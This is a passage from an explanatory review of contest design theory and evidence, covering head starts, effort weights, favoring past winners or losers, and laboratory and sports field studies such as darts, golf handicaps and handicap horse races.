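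A head start can raise the highest effort even when it leaves total effort unchanged. Suppose both contestants value the prize at 8 and would each exert 3.2. With a head start of 1.59, the favored contestant exerts 2.41 and the other exerts 3.99, so the highest effort rises by 0.79. If the valuations are far apart, say 9 and 5, the highest effort rises by 0.79 when the head start goes to the contestant with the lower valuation and falls by 0.79 when it goes to the one with the higher valuation. These two changes cancel on average, so the gain comes from contestants who would otherwise have exerted similar amounts.

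Seel and Wasser find that 1.59 is the best head start if only the highest effort counts. Their equations give these averages:

| | No head start | Head start of 1.59 |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 3.33 | 3.12 |
| Highest effort | 2.50 | 2.53 |
| Winner's effort | 2.50 | 2.44 |

The highest effort rises by just over 1%, while total effort falls by 6%. The winner's effort falls too, because the favored contestant can win with less effort.

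If the designer gives total effort any weight at all, a small enough head start is worse than none. A head start of 0.1, for example, makes everyone with a valuation below 1 give up, but it adds only 0.05 to the unfavored contestant's effort and changes the highest effort only when the two are very close. As the head start shrinks, this gain disappears faster than the loss. A larger head start is worthwhile only if a unit of highest effort is worth at least 3.4 times as much to the designer as a unit of total effort. At that ratio, the best head start jumps from zero to about 0.4.

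Seel and Wasser add that the head start could come from a jury's prejudice, in which case a biased jury might get a higher maximum effort from any one contestant than a fair jury would. The gain is small, so this is a weak defense of biased juries.

Other kinds of favoritism may suit a designer who cares most about the winner's effort. *Differential treatment and the winner's effort in contests with incomplete information* (Wasser and Zhang, 2023) identifies conditions under which every all-pay contest that maximizes the winner's effort treats seemingly identical contestants differently. *Innovation Contests*, by Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, considers a designer who wants a high-quality innovation, where quality depends on both ability and effort. The designer may gain by making the size of the prize depend on who wins.

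### Informing one contestant and favoring the other

A designer may know more than the contestants about what the prize is worth. An employer, for instance, knows more than the candidates about the resources and prospects that come with a job. Deng and colleagues study an all-pay auction in which the designer can share such information with both contestants, only one or neither, and can also weight their efforts.

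Suppose two equally able contestants compete for a prize that is equally likely to be worth 19 or 1 to both of them. If neither knows which, each picks an effort between 0 and 10 at random, and total effort averages 10. The winner's effort averages 6.67.

Now suppose the designer tells one contestant the true value and doubles the weight on the other's effort. The informed contestant gives up if the prize is worth 1 and picks an effort between 0 and 19 if it is worth 19. The uninformed contestant picks an effort between 0 and 9.5 in both cases, averaging 4.75. On average, the winner's effort rises to 7.13 and the highest effort to 7.52, while total effort falls to 9.5.

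Neither step helps by itself. If the designer informs one contestant but weights their efforts equally, the informed contestant never needs to exert more than 10, because an uninformed rival won't exert more than that. If the designer favors one of two equally informed contestants, that contestant can exert less effort. Together, the two steps force a contestant who knows the prize is valuable to work for it, and an uninformed rival keeps competing even when the prize is poor.

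For a designer who cares about the winner's effort, this deliberate inequality is worthwhile only if bad news is rare or very bad. When the contestants are equally matched, the probability of good news times the prize's expected value after good news must be more than four times its expected value after bad news. In this example the first figure is 9.5 and the second is 4, so the condition is met. If the prize's two possible values were 15 and 5, the figures would be 7.5 and 20, and the designer should treat the contestants alike.

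If one contestant is stronger, the required multiple is smaller, for example 3.2 when the stronger contestant's effort costs 60% as much as the weaker one's. The designer should then inform the weaker contestant, because less effort is lost if that contestant gives up, and should compensate the stronger one in the scoring. But if the aim is the highest individual effort, Deng and colleagues find that the designer should inform the stronger contestant. That contestant then needs a heavy handicap and wins less often, which doesn't matter to a designer who can use the best work whoever wins.

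The designer would have to keep the information from leaking and persuade the uninformed contestant to accept the arrangement. Even when the prize could be worth either 19 or 1, the arrangement raises the winner's effort by only 7%, so a modest leak or some resentment could cancel the benefit. A designer who wants to maximize total effort should still follow the usual advice to inform both contestants or neither and to use weights to offset any difference in their costs.

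### Favoring one of two contestants who look alike

*Biased contests for symmetric players* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2016) finds that favoring one of two equal contestants can raise even total effort. In its main example, performance is weighted effort plus luck, and the return to effort doesn't depend on the rival, as in the earlier contest. With weights of 1.2 and 0.8 and costs that grow with effort to the power 1.5, total effort again rises by 4%.

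The winner's effort can rise much more, because the favored contestant both works harder and wins more often. In this example, the favored contestant wins 80% of the time, and the winner's expected effort rises by 28%. (These two figures assume twice the effort cost that Drugov and Ryvkin use. At their cost, even equally weighted contestants would lose money by competing.)

Drugov and Ryvkin show that, for the most common kinds of favoritism, a very slight bias between equals has almost no effect on total effort, the winner's effort or selection. This is because the contestants are interchangeable, so a slight bias toward either must have the same effect. An organizer who must favor someone can therefore do so slightly and lose almost nothing on these measures. Free tickets in a lottery are an exception, since the favored contestant buys correspondingly fewer.

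Larger biases can help when the designer knows that the contestants differ but not which is stronger. Suppose one contestant in a lottery values the prize at 10 and the other at 2. The designer picks one at random and multiplies that contestant's effort by 3.36. If the weaker contestant is picked, total effort rises from 1.67 to 2.89. If the stronger one is picked, total effort falls to 0.64, a smaller change because effort was already low. The average is 1.76, a gain of about 6%. Drugov and Ryvkin find that this kind of random bias raises average total effort only if the stronger contestant's valuation is more than about 3.7 times the weaker one's, so it would fail with valuations of 10 and 6.

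A similar gamble can help a designer who wants to select the ablest contestant. In the contest with luck, suppose an able contestant's effort costs three-quarters as much as a less able one's. With equal weights and high enough costs, being able raises either contestant's chance of winning by 4.9 percentage points. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, it raises the favored contestant's chance by 16.4 points and the other's by 0.6. The unequal weights test one contestant thoroughly instead of both poorly, so when the contestants differ in ability, the abler one wins 58.5% of the time, up from 54.9%.

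Kawamura and Moreno de Barreda (2014), in *Biasing selection contests with ex-ante identical agents*, find that a head start can also help select the abler contestant. For example, suppose two contestants in an all-pay auction are each equally likely to value the prize at 10 or 6, and a higher valuation reflects greater ability. The contestants know both valuations, but the designer knows neither and gives one contestant a head start of 4.

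When the contestants differ in ability and the weaker one gets the head start, the stronger one works harder to offset it and still wins 70% of the time, the same as without a head start. If the stronger one gets it, the weaker one usually gives up, and the stronger one wins 83% of the time. On average, the head start raises the stronger contestant's chance of winning from 70% to 77%. The designer doesn't need to know who is stronger, because a head start of this size doesn't lower that chance even when it goes to the weaker contestant.

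When one contestant is more likely to be able, Kawamura and Moreno de Barreda conclude that the head start should go to that contestant. A designer who wants total effort would give it to the underdog instead. (When selection takes place over several rounds, Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2022), in *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard*, find that favoring early performers in later rounds can improve it.)

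Better selection can also greatly reduce effort. Averaged over all possible pairs, the head start of 4 lowers total effort from 6.4 to 4.53, because equal contestants exert less effort when one has a head start, and unequal contestants exert less when the stronger one has it. An employer who will depend on the winner for years might accept a 29% drop in effort, while the sponsor of a research challenge probably would not. No form of favoritism is best for both, so a designer has to choose an aim before choosing how to favor a contestant.

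## Favoring past winners or past losers

When the same contestants meet more than once, the designer can base favoritism on who won last time. A law firm favors past winners when it assigns its best mentors to its best juniors, while a sports league favors past losers when it lets its worst teams choose new players first. Giving the first-round winner an advantage makes that round more valuable, because winning it also improves the odds in the second. But if the contestants are evenly matched, it makes the second round less even. Giving the first-round loser an advantage makes the first round less valuable, but it can make the second round more even when one contestant is much stronger.

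### Two equal contestants, two rounds

Suppose two contestants compete in two rounds of a lottery contest, and each values the prize in each round at 10. Without favoritism, they spend a combined 5 per round, or 10 in total. Now suppose the designer announces before round one that the round-one winner's effort will count three times as much in round two.

In round two, the winner of round one has a 75% chance of winning, and each contestant spends 10 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 1.875. The earlier winner's expected payoff is 7.5 − 1.875 = 5.625, and the earlier loser's is 2.5 − 1.875 = 0.625. Winning round one is therefore worth 15, the prize of 10 plus the difference of 5 between these payoffs. The contestants are equal in round one, so they spend 7.5 between them. Adding the 3.75 they spend in round two gives a total of 11.25.

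If the designer promises the same advantage to the loser, winning round one is worth 10 − 5 = 5. The contestants spend only 2.5 in round one and still spend 3.75 in round two.

| Weight on the earlier winner's effort | Earlier winner's chance in round two | Effort in round one | Effort in round two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 2.50 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
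| 1.1 | 52.4% | 5.24 | 4.99 | 10.23 |
| 3 | 75% | 7.50 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.09 | 1.65 | 10.74 |

A weight of 3 is best here. If the weight were very large, round one would decide both prizes, and total effort would fall back to 10.

### Why a small advantage for the winner pays

The row for a weight of 1.1 illustrates an argument from *Biased Contests and Moral Hazard* (Meyer, 1992) about two identical employees whose effort their employer can't observe. Each percentage point added to the earlier winner's chance of winning round two raises effort in round one by 0.1. The first point lowers effort in round two by only 0.002, because small changes in the odds hardly affect effort when the odds are nearly even. The gain is first-order and the loss is second-order, so it is always worth giving the winner some advantage. The loss grows with the square of the distance from even odds,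 and once the winner's chance reaches 75%, one more point lowers effort in round two by as much as it raises effort in round one.

In Meyer's model, luck alone decides which of the two employees does better in the first round. The employer still benefits from letting the result affect their careers, because the prospect of this makes both work harder in that round.

Meyer's employer adds a fixed amount to the early winner's output, which is a head start rather than a weight. The argument still holds if the outcome depends on the difference between the two scores. *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (Knyazev and Moser, 2024) shows that in one such contest, both sides exert the same effort whichever has the head start. Its formula implies that a head start that raises the winner's chance to 60% reduces each contestant's incentive in round two by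 4%. The same head start raises the incentive in round one by 20%.

The argument fails for a small number of free tickets in a lottery, since a contestant who gets a free ticket buys one fewer. In the two-round example, giving the earlier winner 1 free ticket lowers effort in round two by 1 and raises it in round one by only 0.5. With 7 free tickets, however, the earlier winner buys none in round two, but the contestants compete so hard for them in round one that total effort rises to 10.42.

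*Two-stage elimination contests with optimal head starts* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for contests in which only some contestants go on to a final. It gives the winner of the first stage a head start against the other finalists and finds that the best head start always increases total effort, however many finalists there are.

In a two-round all-pay auction, giving the first-round winner an advantage moves effort from the second round to the first without changing the total. With no advantage, two equal contestants who value each prize at 10 already put in 20 between them, the full value of both prizes. A head start of 4 for the first-round winner raises their combined effort from 10 to 14 in round one and lowers it from 10 to 6 in round two.

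A designer could also strengthen incentives in round one by moving prize money into it. *Optimal Effort Incentives in Dynamic Tournaments* compares this with giving weight to past performance and finds that the two have very different effects, despite seeming similar. In the lottery example, if past performance carries no weight, moving money between the rounds doesn't change total effort, because each round produces effort equal to half its prize. But if the winner of round one gets a weight of 3 in round two, total effort is highest when all the money is in round two. The contestants then spend 5 in round one purely to gain the advantage and 7.5 in round two, for a total of 12.5.

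### When the loser should get the advantage

All of this assumes equal contestants. Ridlon and Shin (2013), in *Favoring the Winner or Loser in Repeated Contests*, consider a manager who knows that two employees may differ in ability but has only the first round to judge which is stronger. The employees know in advance whether the manager will favor the first-round winner or loser, and they adjust to it. Ridlon and Shin find that favoring the winner produces the most total effort if the employees' abilities are similar, but that favoring the loser raises total effort if their abilities are different enough.

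The lottery example shows the same reversal. Each cell gives effort in round one, effort in round two and the total.

| Valuations | Weight of 3 for the earlier winner | No favoritism | Weight of 3 for the earlier loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 7.50 + 3.75 = 11.25 | 5.00 + 5.00 = 10.00 | 2.50 + 3.75 = 6.25 |
| 10 and 6 | 5.43 + 2.73 = 8.16 | 3.75 + 3.75 = 7.50 | 1.99 + 3.01 = 5.00 |
| 10 and 2 | 1.97 + 0.98 = 2.95 | 1.67 + 1.67 = 3.33 | 1.29 + 2.28 = 3.57 |

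With valuations of 10 and 2, the favorite wins an unbiased first round 83% of the time, so an advantage for the winner usually goes to the contestant who needs it less. If the favorite wins round one and gets a weight of 3, it wins round two 94% of the time, and neither side has much reason to try. If the loser gets the weight instead, the favorite wins round two only 62.5% of the time, and the extra effort in that round more than makes up for the effort lost in round one.

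In the lottery, a slight advantage should go to the earlier winner unless the favorite values the prize more than about 3.1 times as much as the underdog does. With valuations of 10 and 6, a designer who followed the usual advice to level the field and helped the loser this much would lose a third of the effort.

### Best-of-three contests

A different reason to favor the loser arises when the contest can end early. In *Biasing Dynamic Contests Between Ex-Ante Symmetric Players*, Barbieri and Serena (2020) study two equal contestants who play a best-of-three series of lottery contests for a single prize.

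If the prize is worth 10, a tie-break would leave each contestant with an expected payoff of 2.5. In the second match, the leader is therefore playing for an extra 7.5, while the laggard is playing for only 2.5. The leader tries three times as hard and wins 75% of the time. Economists call this the momentum effect, and because of it the contest usually ends after two matches.

Barbieri and Serena show that a designer who can change how efforts are weighted depending on the score should remove momentum completely. The first and third matches should be unbiased, and in the second, the effort of the contestant who is behind should count three times as much as the leader's. Each contestant then has an even chance in every match. The table gives expected effort for a prize of 10, with effort in the third match multiplied by the probability that the match takes place.

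| | First match | Second match | Third match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favoritism | 3.28 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 6.41 |
| Weight of 3 for the laggard | 1.88 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 6.88 |
| Alternating weights of 4.25 | 2.64 | 1.84 | 2.07 | 6.55 |

Here even a small advantage for the leader is a mistake. Meyer's result differs because the contestants in that model always play both rounds. If the designer gives the laggard a weight of 2 instead of 3, the leader has a 60% chance of winning the second match. Effort rises by 0.53 in the first match and falls by only 0.10 in the second, broadly in line with Meyer's argument. But the contestants now reach a tie-break 40% of the time instead of 50%, which reduces expected effort by another 0.50.

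Many organizers can't adjust the rules to the score. A league, for example, usually decides in advance who plays at home in each match. Barbieri and Serena find that in that case the designer should treat two equal contestants differently. The simplest such scheme gives one contestant an advantage in the first match and the other an equal advantage in the second, with a neutral tie-break. The contestant favored in the first match will probably win it, and is then at a disadvantage in the second. The best weight in this scheme is between 4.2 and 4.3, which raises the chance of a tie-break from 25% to 41%.

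The contestants' overall chances are then slightly unequal. The one with the early advantage wins the first match about 66% of the time but the whole contest only about 48%. A coin toss beforehand can decide who gets which role. If the designer can also bias the tie-break, the best plan does so, and the contestants' chances are still unequal. Alternating the advantage raises total effort by only about 2%, compared with 7% for weights that follow the score.

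### Using the second round to find the ablest

*Learning from Coarse Information* (Meyer, 1991) showed that an employer who wants to promote the abler of two people also has reason to favor the early winner. In Meyer's model, the employer sees who did better in each round but not by how much. If both rounds are equally noisy and neither is biased, the second round doesn't help the employer choose. If the same person wins both, the employer would have chosen that person after the first round anyway, and if each wins one, the employer can only choose at random.

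Giving the early winner a head start makes the second result more informative. A first-round loser who wins in spite of it must have done clearly better, and the employer can reasonably let that outweigh the earlier loss. Suppose luck follows a bell curve and the difference in ability is half a standard deviation of the difference in luck. An employer who goes by one round picks the abler person 69% of the time, and a second round without a head start doesn't improve on that. A head start of 0.81 standard deviations for the early winner raises the figure to 74%. An employer who could measure the margins in both rounds would get 76%, so the head start recovers most of the accuracy lost by seeing only who won.

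In Meyer's model, the last round should always favor the leader. In earlier rounds of a longer contest, the best bias is less predictable, and in some settings it favors the early loser.

The size of the head start hardly depends on how much ability matters. In the example, it is 0.83 if the ability difference is a full standard deviation and 0.80 if the difference is close to zero. *Selecting the Best* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2026) concentrates on the second case, in which the first round is almost pure luck. The second round is just as uninformative, so the employer still does best by combining the two rather than ignoring the first. The first-round winner gets the job 79% of the time. If each person wins one round, not counting the head start, the early winner gets the job 58% of the time, so early luck matters more than late luck.

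The employer gains very little accuracy in this extreme case, so the policy is hard to justify to the unlucky candidate unless small differences in ability matter a great deal in the new job. Drugov, Meyer and Möller think this can be true of senior managers. In an earlier model, Drugov and colleagues found that an employer who doesn't know how noisy the rounds are can use the head start that suits rounds decided almost entirely by luck, and still capture most of the benefit over a wide range of conditions.

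Sometimes one contestant starts the first round ahead for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a better-connected family. Drugov and colleagues find that the other contestant works harder to catch up but does not close the whole gap. A first-round win by the disadvantaged contestant is therefore better evidence of ability, and should earn a larger head start in round two than a win by the advantaged one. If the contestants don't differ too much, the initial advantage is less lasting under this policy than under a uniform head start, partly because the disadvantaged contestant tries harder in response.

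The law may bar employers from setting different head starts for different groups. Knyazev and Moser find that in a one-round contest, a single rule for everyone, based on the difference in scores, can at least make a contestant who starts ahead and one who starts behind exert the same, efficient effort. The rule works only with two contestants and only if the initial advantage is not too large.

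### Promises the designer would rather break

In most of these models, the designer announces the rule before round one and keeps to it. But a designer who wants more effort has a reason to drop the rule after round one. In the example with two equal contestants, the promised weight of 3 can no longer raise effort in round one by then, and keeping it lowers effort in round two from 5 to 3.75. If the contestants expect the designer to drop the rule, they exert only 5 in round one, and total effort is 10 again.

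When contestants are unequal, the designer is more tempted to help the loser, and doing so can produce less total effort than never using favoritism. Suppose the valuations are 10 and 6, and the designer doesn't know which contestant has which. The winner of round one is more likely to be the one with the higher valuation, so a designer who cares only about the effort still to come will want to help the loser, with a best weight of about 1.15. The contestants anticipate this and compete less for the first prize, and total effort is 7.28. A designer who could promise never to favor anyone would get 7.5, and one who could promise the winner a weight of 3 would get 8.16.

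Even a designer who should favor the loser will go too far if they wait until after round one to choose the weight. At 10 and 2, the best weight to promise the loser in advance is about 2.3, which produces a total of 3.61. A designer who waits will choose about 4.4, which lowers the total to 3.34, barely more than with no favoritism.

An employer who mainly wants the ablest person has no such problem. In Drugov and colleagues' model, the employer chooses the head start after the first round, and favoring the winner is still the best way to choose between the two contestants. They also show that the same head start produces the most total effort if luck dominates and the contestants know no more about their abilities than the employer does. Contestants can therefore believe a promise to favor early winners, because keeping it helps the employer pick well. Other designers need something else,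 such as a contract, to hold them to the rule. A firm can arrange a contract more easily than a state dealing with other states can.

### Losing on purpose

A rule that helps losers gives contestants a reason to hold back. With valuations of 10 and 2 and a weight of 3 for the earlier loser, the favorite cuts its round-one effort from 1.39 to 0.97, while the underdog raises its effort from 0.28 to 0.33. The favorite still wants to win, because the first-round prize is worth more to it than the advantage it gives up by winning.

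That changes if the first prize is small. Suppose two equal contestants compete for a prize of 4 in round one and 10 in round two, and the loser of round one gets a weight of 3 in round two. The advantage is worth 5 and the first prize only 4, so both would rather lose round one and neither makes any effort in it. Total effort is 3.75, compared with 7 without favoritism. The first round is worth winning only if the designer keeps the weight below about 2.3.

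Late in the season, an American football team that can no longer reach the playoffs may get a better pick of new players by losing. In *Tanking from the Start*, Ahmed argues that effort falls even before that point. In Ahmed's model, an employer who sees a failure in the first period may stop caring whether the second succeeds, much as a team's owners may stop caring about wins once the playoffs are out of reach. The more likely this is, the less effort the employee makes in the first period, when success still matters to everyone.

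## Experiments and field studies of favoritism

The theory predicts that unequal contestants try less hard than equal ones, and that a designer can recover the lost effort by favoring the underdog. People often cite evidence for the first prediction as support for the second, but evidence that mismatched employees slack off doesn't show that bonus points would help. In most studies of either prediction, underdogs behave roughly as expected. Favorites often don't, which makes the effect on total effort hard to predict.

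### Inequality without favoritism

In *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, March and Sahm had 192 students in Munich play 30 rounds of a lottery contest against changing opponents. In half of the sessions, every point a student spent bought one ticket. In the other half, one member of each pair, the favorite, got two tickets per point, and the students took turns in that role. The prize was 200 points for the first 20 rounds and 1,000 points, worth €10, for the last ten. Theory predicts that with this advantage, the favorite and the underdog each spend 11% less than equal contestants would. The table gives average spending for the larger prize.

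| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal contestants | 250 | 260 |
| Underdog | 222 | 191 |
| Favorite | 222 | 259 |

Underdogs spent 27% less than equal contestants, while favorites spent about the same. March and Sahm conclude that a gap of this size discourages only the weaker contestant. They suggest that favorites feel they deserve to win and spend more than predicted to avoid the disappointment of losing. The evidence is much stronger for underdogs than for favorites. The standard error of the change in favorites' spending is about 22 points, so the experiment can't rule out the predicted fall of 28.

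Total spending fell by 14%, close to the predicted 11%. A designer could favor one of two equal contestants by giving it two tickets per point, so the experiment also supports the prediction that such a weight lowers total effort in a lottery. However, the two contestants didn't share the reduction as predicted.

A two-to-one gap may be too narrow to show whether favorites spend less against weaker opponents. At four to one, the formula predicts that both contestants spend 36% less than they would if they were equally matched. March and Sahm cite an experiment by Rockenbach and Waligora in which favorites with a two-to-one advantage spent about as much as they did against an equal opponent, but those with a four-to-one advantage spent less.

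*Heterogeneity in Rent-Seeking Contests with Multiple Stages* (Hoertnagl, Kerschbamer and colleagues, 2023) found almost the opposite pattern. In it, 400 students in Innsbruck played lottery contests in groups of four, with two semifinals and a final. A ticket cost either 1 or 2.5 units of the experiment's currency, and the prize was 240. By the paper's formulas, total spending should be 180 when all four contestants pay the same price. When two pay each price, it should fall to 169 if each semifinal pairs contestants who pay the same price, and to 136 if each pairs contestants who pay different prices. Contestants with cheap tickets did spend less in the final when they faced a weaker rival. Those with expensive tickets did not cut back against stronger rivals and sometimes spent more, so total spending was not reliably lower in the unequal groups.

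Hoertnagl and colleagues suggest that people may get a special satisfaction from beating a rival who has an advantage. The stakes may also matter, because the Innsbruck prize was only €1.20. In Munich, underdogs clearly cut back when the prize was €10. When it was €2, they cut back by about 10%, and the difference was statistically significant only after March and Sahm adjusted for the students' characteristics.

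Professional sport offers higher stakes and more experienced contestants. Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, studied 4,776 darts matches played between 2010 and 2020 by more than 400 players. Many pairings came from a random draw, and a player's scoring doesn't directly depend on the opponent's. The weaker player performed worse as the gap in ability grew, even when the gap was moderate. The stronger player performed slightly better, particularly in the first half of the match, and the best players accounted for most of this improvement.

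A darts score measures performance, not effort, and a player who tries harder may not throw better. Brox and Goller suggest that strong players may choke under the pressure of a close match, or may dread losing to somebody much weaker. But the scores do respond to incentives. Stronger players perform worse when winning the current match is worth less because the likely opponent in the next round is stronger. This makes it harder to dismiss their failure to relax against weak opponents as a result of measuring performance instead of effort.

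*Incentive Effects in Asymmetric Tournaments*, a study of the German Hockey League, finds that games between unequal teams are less intense and that only the favorites reduce their effort. This doesn't refute the darts result, because hockey teams can respond to each other during play and may save their players for later games. Together, though, these studies give little support to the idea that inequality generally makes both sides try less hard.

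### Overspending and what it does to the tests

Contestants in laboratory experiments often spend more than theory predicts. In Munich, equal contestants spent 60 points on the smaller prize, compared with a predicted 50. One common explanation is that people enjoy winning for its own sake as well as for the money.

If subjects also enjoy winning itself, the relative gap between them is smaller than the money prizes imply. Suppose a favorite values the prize at 10, an underdog values it at 6, and winning gives either of them an extra 2 units of pleasure. They will behave as if the prize were worth 12 and 8. In an all-pay auction without favoritism, total effort is then 6.67 instead of 4.8. The best handicap raises total effort by 50%, rather than the 67% predicted from the money prizes. The best weight on the underdog's effort also falls from 1.67 to 1.5, so an experimenter who relied on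 the money prizes would set it too high. The best head start is still 4, because the difference between the valuations hasn't changed.

Overspending is less of a problem when experimenters compare two groups than when they compare one group with an exact prediction. If everyone spent 20% too much, the percentage difference between two groups would still be right. But overspending is rarely so uniform. In Munich, with the larger prize, the favorites spent 17% more than predicted and the underdogs 14% less.

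Another difficulty arises if the theory predicts that contestants will spend the maximum allowed. They can then err only by spending less, so every mistake lowers average spending.

### Favoritism in the laboratory

*Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) reports the pioneering experiment on favoritism. Participants chose how much effort to buy with money, and some had to pay more than others for the same effort. Because the experimenters set these costs, they could compensate the disadvantaged exactly, too little or too much. Removing discriminatory rules, which Schotter and Weigelt call an equal opportunity law, raised everyone's effort. Favoring participants with higher costs always benefited them, but whether it raised or lowered effort depended on the size of their disadvantage and of the compensation.

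Later papers sometimes describe the result more favorably than Schotter and Weigelt do. Brown and Chowdhury (2016), in *The Hidden Perils of Affirmative Action*, cite it as showing that both policies raise all contestants' effort, but Schotter and Weigelt claim this only for equal opportunity laws. Schotter and Weigelt's mixed result fits the theory better, since too much compensation makes a contest unequal again. The experiment can't show how people respond to favoritism that makes up for a real disadvantage, because the experimenters created the disadvantage.

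*Designing contests between heterogeneous contestants* (Llorente-Saguer, Sheremeta and Szech, 2022) tested two other ways to help the underdog in an all-pay auction. One is a cap on bids, which stops the favorite from outbidding an underdog who bids the maximum. The other is to let the underdog win most or all ties, which are common at the maximum bid. In Bonn, 240 participants played 40 rounds each, half as a favorite who valued the prize at 180 and half as an underdog who valued it at 60. Each cell gives the predicted average bid, then the observed average in the later rounds of each role.

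| Rule | Underdog | Favorite | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effective cap, even chances in a tie | 10.0, 12.4 | 30.0, 33.3 | 40.0, 45.7 |
| Cap of 29, even chances in a tie | 29.0, 20.2 | 29.0, 25.2 | 58.0, 45.4 |
| Cap of 53, even chances in a tie | 10.0, 17.5 | 30.0, 35.2 | 40.0, 52.8 |
| Cap of 53, underdog wins five ties in six | 47.0, 26.1 | 33.3, 25.7 | 80.3, 51.9 |
| Cap of 53, underdog wins every tie | 45.2, 31.2 | 23.4, 27.0 | 68.6, 58.2 |

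In theory, the cap of 29 should have raised total bids by 45%, but it left them unchanged. Bids without a cap were higher than predicted, and with the cap both contestants were predicted to bid the maximum, so any mistake lowered the total. The fourth rule, which approximates the best possible combination of cap and tie-break, should have doubled total bids, but they rose by only 14%, an increase that Llorente-Saguer and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

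The underdogs bid more under both rules, as predicted, but the favorites canceled much of the gain by bidding less. Under the fourth rule, favorites bid zero far more often than they should have. These zero bids were mistakes even given how the underdogs actually behaved, because almost any small positive bid would have earned the favorite more.

An earlier version of the paper, *Designing Contests Between Heterogeneous Contestants* (2016), concluded that caps can also improve revenue (total bids). The published version is more cautious. It compares only six independent groups per rule, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement, though not one close to the predicted doubling.

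The experiment does not test the main claims about head starts and handicaps. For valuations of 180 and 60, theory predicts that the best head start would raise total effort to 160 and the best handicap to 120, both well above the 90 predicted for the best combination of cap and tie-break. The favorites' tendency to give up suggests that actual effort could fall short of those figures, because a large head start works only if the favorite responds by bidding more.

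### Bonus points for schoolchildren

Calsamiglia, Franke and Rey-Biel (2010), in *The Incentive Effects of Affirmative Action in a Real-Effort Tournament*, used an existing disadvantage. Only one of two similar private schools in Barcelona taught pupils to solve sudoku puzzles in math class. The researchers paired 336 pupils aged 10 to 13 across the schools and gave them 30 minutes to solve simple puzzles. The pupil with the higher score in each pair won a €7 book voucher.

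In some classrooms, the inexperienced pupils received no help. In others, they were credited with either a fixed number of extra puzzles (a head start) or extra puzzles in proportion to the number they solved (a weight on their effort). The table gives averages for pupils who knew about the difference in experience.

| Bonus for inexperienced pupils | Puzzles they solved | Their score with the bonus | Experienced pupils' score |
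|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 22.9 | 35.6 |
| 8 puzzles | 22.6 | 30.6 | 38.0 |
| 20 puzzles | 27.0 | 47.0 | 35.4 |
| 1 for every 2 solved | 24.3 | 36.4 | 36.5 |
| 1 for every 1 solved | 22.1 | 44.1 | 37.7 |

After adjusting for age, grades and a short practice round, Calsamiglia and colleagues estimate that the bonuses led inexperienced pupils to solve about 4 more puzzles each. They found no clear difference between the four bonuses. Among experienced pupils, the least able solved more when their rivals received a bonus, while the most able solved slightly fewer.

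Without the adjustment, the inexperienced pupils who received a bonus solved only 1.1 more puzzles on average than those who didn't, and most simple comparisons between groups were not statistically significant. The evidence that favoritism did not reduce performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that it raised performance.

Even so, the result counts against a common objection to bonus points, that recipients will use them as a substitute for work. The theory of all-pay auctions with private information also predicts that an underdog with a head start will exert less effort on average, but these pupils didn't. This may be because they had little to gain by easing off. They could stop and draw, but they had to stay in the classroom for the full half hour. An applicant who can use a bonus to skip weeks of study has more to gain.

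The bonuses raised the inexperienced pupils' chance of winning from 23% to 51%, averaged over all possible pairings. But not every contest was even, because two of the four bonuses overcompensated the typical pupil and one undercompensated. The winners' average performance was 3% lower than without favoritism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Within each school year, it fell by a statistically significant 6% to 8%. Experienced pupils considered the fixed bonuses less fair than the proportional ones.

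In *Affirmative Action and Human Capital Investment*, Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022) studied work done before a contest. They paid students based on their mathematics exam performance relative to others, and recorded how much each student used a study website before the exam. Some students competed under a rule that favored disadvantaged students. An earlier version of the paper says the students were in the fifth to eighth grades.

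The rule raised average study effort and exam performance. Most of the disadvantaged students studied more and scored higher, which Cotton and colleagues attribute to less discouragement. The most able disadvantaged students did worse. This fits the theory, because a student who was already likely to win can use the advantage to win with less work. The study provides better evidence on preparation than the Barcelona experiment, but it can't show whether students would respond the same way over several years of school, with a university place at stake.

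### Golf handicaps, first throws and sabotage

Some amateur golf tournaments rank players by their actual scores, and others by scores adjusted for their handicaps, which contest theory calls head starts. Franke (2011), in *The Incentive Effects of Leveling the Playing Field*, compared how the same golfers performed under the two rules and found that they did significantly better when the handicaps counted. This comparison removes permanent differences in skill between players, but it can't remove every difference between the tournaments or between the days on which a golfer chooses to enter one or the other.

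In darts, the player who throws first has a head start in the race to 501 points. Brox and Goller used the partly random assignment of this advantage to estimate its effect. The head start improved the weaker player's performance without harming the stronger player's, and it helped more when the gap in ability was wider. This supports the idea that a head start can encourage an underdog, but a single throw is a small advantage, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the underdog started with, say, 200 of the 501 points.

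The Bonn favorites gave up when the rules put them at a disadvantage, but the darts favorites did not. One difference is that a stronger darts player still wins most matches when the opponent throws first. A small head start may therefore be safer than theory alone suggests, because a designer can't count on favorites to respond correctly to a large one.

Favoritism can also increase effort that the designer doesn't want. In Brown and Chowdhury's model, contestants can try to improve their own performance or to damage a rival's. Either kind of effort is more likely to decide the result when the contestants are closely matched, so handicapping the stronger one encourages both kinds.

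Brown and Chowdhury tested this with data on 19,635 British horse races from 2011 and 2012. In 60% of them, the handicap races, the better horses carried extra weight. This made the races more even. The betting favorite won 27.5% of the handicap races and 41.4% of the others. To measure sabotage, Brown and Chowdhury counted the cases in which racing officials found a jockey guilty of interfering with another horse. There were 6.8 cases per thousand runners in handicap races and 4.6 in the others.

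Brown and Chowdhury estimate that the odds of interference were 57% higher in handicap races, after adjusting for distance, prize money and other features of each race. Jockeys who rode in both kinds of race also interfered more often in the handicap races, so rougher jockeys choosing those races can't fully explain the result. Interference was more common in close races whether or not the horses carried handicaps, as the model predicts. But closeness explains only part of the difference, because the odds were still about 39% higher in handicap races after adjusting for it.

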